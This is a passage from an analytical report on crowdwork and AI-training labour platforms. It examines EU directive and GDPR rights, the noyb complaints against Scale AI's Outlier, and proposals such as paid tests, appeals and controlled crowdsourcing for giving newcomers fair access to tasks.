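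These rules protect contractors as well as employees, and they apply to foreign platforms when people work in the EU. Workers who reach a platform through a vendor must get the same protection as those who deal with it directly, which matters for people who reach UHRS through Clickworker. The directive does not protect a worker in Cairo, even if the client is in Paris.

Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If they request a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct the decision or pay compensation only if the decision infringed the worker's rights. A review could therefore leave a lawful ranking formula unchanged even if the formula is bad at finding good workers.

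Stricter rules apply when a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account. A human must make the decision, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day it takes effect. Mindrift blocked Blessing, the Nigerian worker, without telling her which rule she had broken. She would have had a right to reasons if she had worked in an EU country with these rules in force.

The rights to explanation and review do not apply to "business users", which an earlier EU regulation defines as people who professionally offer goods or services to consumers through a platform. Most microtask workers probably keep these rights, because an AI company that buys labelled photographs is not a consumer.

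The directive could also ease the cold-start problem slightly. Workers can have a platform send their ratings and reviews directly to another platform, although the second platform doesn't have to give them any weight. Platforms must also tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, grouped by level of activity. On request, they must add the average hours and income of regular workers. These averages would reveal little about inequality, and they would leave out people who rarely get work.

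EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Haász adds that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had already met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia as having put it into law.

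A directive generally gives people rights against a private company only once national law includes them, so workers in most of the EU can't yet rely on these rights. Some governments may also use the change in law to take rights away. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws.

### Data protection and the complaints against Scale AI

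The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already lets people in every member state ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. A Prolific participant in the EU could use this right to ask for their internal score. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that workers can also object to automated decisions, but that many commentators consider the GDPR poorly suited to the workplace.

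The GDPR can sometimes help people outside the EU. Researchers have used it to seek employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that outsourcing companies had never given to their content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria.

People have stronger rights when a decision is fully automated and affects them significantly. They can then ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU AI Act and GDPR*, point out that automated processing includes simple rule-based algorithms, so even a yes-or-no filter could qualify.

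These stronger rules may not apply when a person is involved in the decision. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* describes a September 2025 ruling on software that assessed jobseekers' prospects. The court found no prohibited automated decision, because advisers could override the software. A platform could make the same argument if its managers actually choose among the workers its software recommends. The directive closes this gap by also covering decisions that software only supports.

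Other rulings are more helpful to workers. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's automated assignment of rides as a decision that significantly affected drivers. Missing one ride costs a driver little, so the ruling makes most sense if the system's effect is considered over many rides. A microtask worker could similarly argue that a system that withholds hundreds of small tasks significantly affects them.

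In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a platform's score might count as a decision even when clients make the final choice. This seems more likely for a statistical prediction, such as the one Amazon used to select Masters, than for a simple approval rate.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a credit case that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. They may be able to do this by telling people how different data would have changed the result. A company cannot automatically refuse because an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which checks it confidentially and decides how much the person may see.

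Regulators now have a chance to apply these principles to AI-training work. On 27 October 2026, noyb and three partners, including Raymond's research group DiPLab, filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands.

Most of the allegations concern surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. noyb also wants regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how Outlier assigns tasks. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the complaints allege that some workers' requests for data went unanswered. If so, those workers lost their most direct way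 to find out what Outlier had recorded about them.

Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when the article appeared on 3 November. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people can freely refuse it, and it is doubtful that workers can if refusing means losing access to work. Workers could also validly consent to tracking and still not know how Outlier decides who gets a project.

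The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but enforcing it against them could be difficult. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, asks whether regulators will fine a company with no base in the EU. If they do, the fine may be hard to collect. Of the four countries where noyb filed complaints, only Italy met the deadline for the new directive, so workers in the other three still depend mainly on the GDPR.

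### When a worker is never offered a task

All these laws are easiest to apply when a platform does something visible, such as suspending an account. A worker who never gets an offer has no message to dispute and may not know that the platform chose someone else. No court appears to have settled whether not offering a microtask worker a task counts as a decision about that worker. The table gives the most likely answers if Carla already does some work on the platform and the work she loses is significant.

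| Why Carla got no offer | Convention 193 | EU directive | GDPR rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm ranked other workers higher | Probably a decision | Probably a decision | Probably a decision |
| A client's filter excluded her | Unclear | Probably a decision | Unclear |
| A manager chose others from a list made by software | Probably not covered | Probably a decision | Probably not covered |
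| Faster workers took every place on an open list | No decision | No decision | No decision |

The directive gives Carla the best case because its definition expressly includes decisions that affect access to work assignments. It is less clear whether the definition covers client filters, since the client sets the condition and the platform's software only applies it. A platform could also argue that being excluded from one ten-cent task has no significant effect. Carla would have to show that she had lost a substantial amount of work overall because of filters.

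Someone who has passed onboarding but never received a task may be in a weaker position than Carla. The directive's right to an explanation applies to people "performing platform work", and this person has not performed any. The convention covers people whom a platform has employed or engaged, which may or may not include someone on a waiting list. The GDPR avoids this problem because it protects anyone whose personal data the platform processes.

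A platform may also have no record of the tasks a worker missed, because its software can list the people who qualify for a task without storing the names of those who don't. The right of access covers only data that exists. A monthly summary would be more useful to workers than a right to ask about offers they never saw. It could show Carla that clients posted 1,000 tasks, that she was eligible for 300, and that the approval-rate filter excluded her from 450 of the other 700.

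## Opening tasks to more workers

Carla could learn from a monthly summary that a filter had kept her from 450 tasks, but she still couldn't do any of them. Several proposals would give workers like her a chance to do such tasks. Somebody has to bear the burden of finding out whether a newcomer works well, and at the moment newcomers bear much of it through qualification labour. The proposals differ mainly in who would bear it instead.

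### Lower thresholds and paid tests

The simplest change is for clients to lower the number of approved tasks they require. Kummerfeld recommends dropping this filter or running a preliminary test to find the lowest threshold that suits the task. The client would pay for the test and risk getting worse work. In his experiment, 216 people did the harder language task for 60 cents each, or about $130 in total before fees. A more reliable comparison, with 170 workers on each side of a single threshold, would have cost about $204. That is reasonable for a $5,000 job, but a client with $10 to spend on photographs would have to rely on someone else's results.

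Opening tasks to more workers would also disadvantage experienced workers, who would face more competition for the better tasks. Kummerfeld also warns that clients might require a higher approval rate instead, which would leave workers more exposed to unfair rejections.

A test lets people qualify without a record of past work, but those who fail may go unpaid. Suppose 100 people take a ten-minute test and 25 pass. Paying everyone at a rate of $12 an hour costs the client $200, or $8 for each person who passes. Paying only those who pass saves the client $150, but the other 75 people have worked for nothing. Kummerfeld objects to unpaid screening questions for this reason.

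A client can also let everyone do the job, pay them all and discard the worst answers. The client then bears the whole cost. If it discards a quarter of the answers, each one it keeps costs a third more.

### Controlled crowdsourcing

Kummerfeld prefers a method known as controlled crowdsourcing, in which the best performers on a short open task go on to the main job. Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019) used it for a difficult language task in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*. Workers wrote questions about the verbs in a sentence, such as who might be arrested, and marked the answers in the text.

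The researchers first opened a round to workers across Mechanical Turk, then contacted those who had done reasonably well. These workers read short guidelines and practised on two sets of 15 verbs. After each set, the researchers emailed them their mistakes and the answers they had missed. For each worker, the training took about two paid hours and half an hour of a trainer's time. Thirty people took part, and 11 went on to the main job.

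That makes 60 hours of workers' time and 15 of a trainer's. At $10 an hour for the workers and $30 for the trainer, each of the 11 would have cost about $95 to find and train, not counting the first round.

The workers' final annotations included 95.5 per cent of the correct answers in a reference set that three of the researchers had compiled, compared with 70.5 per cent in an earlier project that used untrained crowdworkers. The share of the workers' answers that were right was 88 per cent, similar to the earlier project's 86 per cent. Annotation cost 54.2 cents per verb, slightly more than the earlier project's 51 cents, but it produced more questions and answers per verb, so the cost of each question with its answers fell from about 22 cents to 19. These costs seem to exclude training.

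Selection and training don't explain all of the improvement. Roit and colleagues also had two people annotate each verb and a third combine their work, while the earlier project relied on one person to write the questions. A careful second annotator would have found some of the missing answers anyway.

The method also works on Prolific. For *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), people annotated a trial text, saw their results immediately, and qualified for further work if they got at least half of it right. One version of the job had 199 workers and the other had 43. But only native English speakers with a degree who lived in one of four countries could take the trial. Newcomers to Prolific who met those conditions had a fair chance, but the conditions excluded fluent speakers in Kenya, for example.

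Controlled crowdsourcing gives people a better way into a selected pool, but it doesn't spread the work much further. The 11 selected workers did all of the main job, and someone who joined Mechanical Turk a week after the first round could not have joined them unless the client had repeated that round.

### Portable records and appeals

Workers with a good record would benefit if they could take it to other platforms. When Mechanical Turk closed, someone with 100,000 approvals there became a beginner on any platform that counts only its own tasks. The EU directive will let workers transfer their ratings, but the new platform has to interpret them. A 98 per cent approval rate is weak evidence of good work if the old platform's clients approved almost everything.

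Portable records would not help people who have no record, and could make things harder for them. If experienced workers arrive with thousands of approvals, clients have less reason to try a newcomer. Workers with an undeserved rejection would have to either bring it with them or risk making a new platform suspicious by not transferring their record.

Appeals would help with undeserved rejections. Besides mediation, Raymond and colleagues recommend stricter limits on clients' power to reject work. The platform would bear most of the cost of appeals, but this cost need not be large. At the rejection rate that Hara and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, a million tasks would lead to about 6,000 rejections. If workers appealed a tenth of them and each appeal took ten minutes, the platform would need 100 hours of staff time.

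The benefit to a worker stuck just below a 99 per cent threshold is much greater. Reversing one rejection spares that worker from having to earn up to 99 more approvals, which would take nearly four hours at Kummerfeld's 140 seconds a task. If only these workers appealed, and just one appeal in ten succeeded, appeals would still save workers more time than staff spent on them. Unlike a cap on rejections, appeals would also leave clients free to reject bad work.

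### Why clients give too few first chances

Suppose trying a newcomer costs a client $10 in time and mistakes, and half of newcomers are good. A good newcomer's record is worth $60 over the next year through better work, higher pay and less testing. The average trial is then worth $30, three times what it costs. But other clients can see the record and compete for the worker, so most of that value goes to them and to the worker. If the first client gets only $10 of the $60, the average trial is worth $5 to that client, half of what it costs, so it makes sense for the client to hire someone with a record instead.

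In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested this reasoning on oDesk, a freelance marketplace that later became part of Upwork. She advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours, hired 952 applicants at random and compared them with applicants she had not hired. She gave some of the people she hired a brief public evaluation and others a detailed one.

Getting one of these jobs substantially improved people's later employment, and so did getting a detailed evaluation. Among workers with no previous experience on the site, those she hired earned almost three times as much over the next two months as those she didn't. Because she chose people at random, greater ability can't explain the difference.

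These workers may have taken some of their new jobs from others, in which case the market as a whole gained less than they did. Pallais therefore also estimated the effect on the wider market. Her results suggest that total employment rose and wages fell, as one would expect if clients had more workers they could trust. She concluded that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment. But because wages fell, part of the newcomers' gain came out of established workers' earnings.

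A first chance can also hurt a worker. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) cites research by Pallais and others showing that public reviews help people who do well but stop those who do badly from getting more work.

Newcomers on a freelance site can improve their chances of getting a first job by asking for less money. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by sending 2,812 applications to 703 data-entry jobs from profiles created for the study. Half the applications asked for the full budget and half for 80 per cent of it. Low bids made clients more likely to reply, and they helped novices more than veterans. The researchers estimate that novices who always bid low would earn twice as much in their first year as those who always asked for the full amount.

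Few novices bid low, partly because they fear that clients will take a low price as a sign of poor work. In a second experiment, only 5.5 per cent of novices in the control group bid below the budget for a job. When the advertisement said that the client would not judge quality by price, 20.5 per cent did. But these experiments don't show what would happen if every novice bid low. The advantage would presumably shrink, and clients would get the same work for less.

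On most microtask platforms, the client sets the price, so workers can't underbid each other. Pallais's theory predicts that when workers can't compensate clients for hiring them, as here, too few get a first chance. Qualification labour is an indirect substitute for underbidding, but the discount goes to the clients who post low-paid tasks rather than to those who later rely on the worker's record.

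Her results need some adjustment before they apply to microtasks. A ten-hour job with a written review gives clients much more information about a worker than one approved image label, so a single microtask would not triple anyone's earnings. Clients also risk far less by trying out a new worker when a task takes a minute and they can compare several people's answers. The problem she describes is probably more serious on platforms such as Outlier, where workers need onboarding and training before they can start a project.

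Selected pools partly solve the client's problem of finding good workers. A client who tests 100 strangers and keeps the list of good ones private gets most of the benefit of the test. But other clients learn nothing from it, so the workers have to prove themselves again elsewhere unless the platform runs the test and shares the results.

### Places for newcomers and rules designed by workers

A platform could also require clients to reserve some tasks for workers without a record. If a client kept ten of its 100 photographs for newcomers who were right 85 per cent of the time, it could expect 94 correct labels instead of 95. At ten cents a photograph, Asha would lose a dollar. Unlike a minimum-share guarantee, the reservation would stop helping each newcomer once they had built a record. It would also give people a reason to open new accounts, so the platform would have to check identities.

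Workers proposed something similar in a study of Amara On Demand, a nonprofit platform that pays people to subtitle and translate videos. For *The platform belongs to those who work on it!*, Rozas, Saldivar and Zelickson (2021) interviewed 25 workers and staff, then held a workshop with six Brazilian Portuguese translators.

Amara gave most tasks to whoever claimed them first. One translator said she had learned to "wake up with my computer right next to me". Amara had already limited people to one task at a time, partly because some used scripts to grab work, but workers still competed hard for tasks. The system wasn't especially fast for customers either, because someone could claim a video on the first day and not start until the third, while a colleague who could have started immediately got nothing.

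The translators came up with three alternatives:

- **Taking turns.** The platform would offer each task to one person, who would have 24 business hours to accept it. Whoever had worked the fewest minutes that month would come first. Some of Amara's reviewers already shared out their work like this with a spreadsheet.
- **Reputation.** People would earn points for quality, for meeting deadlines and for making the corrections reviewers asked for. Novices would get short, non-technical videos, and veterans longer and more technical ones.
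- **Matching by content.** The platform would offer people videos on subjects they knew or liked. Some suggested sending legal videos to people with law degrees, but one translator pointed out that they had become translators because they didn't like law that much.

One participant worried that a newcomer with a low first rating would get too little work to improve. They suggested counting only the last five or ten videos, so that early mistakes would drop out of the record. On Mechanical Turk, a worker could outweigh an old rejection only with more approvals.

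Taking turns removes fast workers' advantage and may delay clients' work. If three people in a row let an offer expire, a one-minute video waits three days before anyone starts it. On a platform for microtasks, offers would need to expire within minutes, which would again favour people who sit at their computers all day. Everyone at Amara had also passed a test and an interview, so taking turns would share the work among people the platform had already admitted. Rozas and colleagues had not yet tried any of the three models, and six translators are too few to represent the platform's 900 or more.

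### The same work shared among more people

Raymond and colleagues want platforms to encourage clients to offer tasks to "the largest pool possible", instead of helping them select workers by strict criteria. Clients would have less control over quality, but the more serious objection is that this change could hurt workers.

If 100 people share $5,000 of work equally, each earns $50, compared with $10 if 500 people share it. Each person also has to find the job, read the instructions and perhaps take a test. The table assumes that these steps take each person one unpaid hour and that the work pays $10 an hour.

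| Workers | Earnings each | Unpaid hours in total | Hourly pay, counting unpaid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | 100 | $8.33 |
| 500 | $10 | 500 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $5 | 1,000 | $3.33 |

If wider access raised the number of workers from 100 to 500, it would therefore split the same money into smaller amounts and waste 400 more hours of people's time.

This waste can be large on freelance platforms. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied a marketplace where, in an average month between 2008 and 2010, about 16,600 people applied for work and only 1,100 were hired. They estimate that, over 30 months, the people who were hired gained $4.52 million beyond the least they would have accepted. But workers sent more than 4.4 million applications in that time. Assuming each took five minutes, Stanton and Thomas estimate that workers' net gain was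 only $2.05 million, so the time spent applying was worth more than half of what workers gained from being hired.

More recent figures also suggest a large oversupply of workers. Ahmed and colleagues found an average of 64 applications per data-entry vacancy in 2025. Among more than 10,000 data-entry freelancers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, 44 per cent had never completed a job on the platform. These figures, too, are for freelancers, but many of the American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity also spent hours each week waiting for tasks.

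The newsletter Breaking Even This Week reported in April 2026 that Telus had more than a million annotators, and that empty queues were the most common complaint about the company, at 17.3 per cent of posts. People with plenty of work have less reason to post, so this figure doesn't show how many queues were empty. The newsletter also reported that the delivery company DoorDash had launched an AI-training programme for its 8 million couriers in March. If even one in 100 took it up, that would add 80,000 people. Meanwhile, according to the newsletter, general AI-training work was moving to cheaper countries or to machines.

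One reply is that restricting tasks doesn't raise workers' total earnings. If 100 people get $50 and 400 get nothing, the total is the same as if all 500 get $10. This is a good answer to the claim that wider access creates poverty, but $50 may pay a bill that $10 can't, and the extra unpaid hours are still a loss.

Work is also rarely shared equally. If the $5,000 were as concentrated as tasks on Mechanical Turk, where the most active tenth of workers did about 74 per cent of them, ten people would earn $370 each and the other 90 about $14. Opening the job to more people could then take money mainly from the top ten. That would depend on how the platform allocated the tasks, because on an open list the same ten might still get most of them.

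The amount of work can change. Pallais's experiment suggests that clients hire more when they have more workers they can trust. But Stanton and Thomas calculate that a 10 per cent tax on clients' hiring would cut the number of jobs enough to leave both clients and workers worse off, even if workers received the revenue. Making clients pay for tests and training could have a similar effect, although a good test, unlike a tax, gets the client better work in return.

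Stanton and Thomas also found that an oversupply of workers does not necessarily push pay down to the lowest amount people will accept. Clients considered only 18 applicants on average, mostly those who applied early, and did not treat them as interchangeable. The people they hired gained about $1.97 an hour. These findings are less reassuring for microtasks, where one qualified person can often replace another and the client sets the price.

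Platforms can avoid much of the unpaid time by making many workers eligible but letting only some of them compete for each job. With five jobs of $5,000 each, a platform could make all 500 workers eligible but offer each job to a different 100. Each worker would earn $50 from one job and spend one unpaid hour instead of five. Their hourly pay would stay at $8.33, although they would have work only a fifth of the time. They could make better use of the rest of their time if they knew when their turn was coming.

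Paying workers for waiting would make platforms more careful about how many they recruit. Raymond and colleagues ask platforms to insist that working time be calculated fairly, which could include counting time spent looking for tasks.

Prolific limits how many participants can join. In July 2021, a TikTok video brought in about 30,000 new participants, mostly young women, according to Charalambides's *We recently went viral on TikTok* (2021). That October, after a record number of sign-ups, the company introduced a waiting list. Charalambides's *We're introducing a waitlist for new participants* (2021) explained that Prolific wanted everyone on the site to get "a meaningful number of studies", and had found that this was associated with better work.

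Abolishing the list could leave participants with very little work. In 2025 they averaged roughly 40 hours each. If the two million or more people on the waiting list joined and the amount of work stayed the same, the average would fall below four hours. At the minimum rate of $8 an hour, average yearly pay would be about $29 instead of $320.

A platform can limit sign-ups and still open more tasks to its existing workers. Prolific does some of this by sending fewer study invitations to workers who have recently done many studies. The limit disadvantages people waiting to join, who at least don't spend their days looking for tasks when none are available, but who can do nothing to improve their chances of getting in. According to Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*, the company invites people to join according to demand for their demographic group and expertise, so one person may get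 in within hours while another waits for months or longer. Because the list isn't a queue, people on it can't check their progress.
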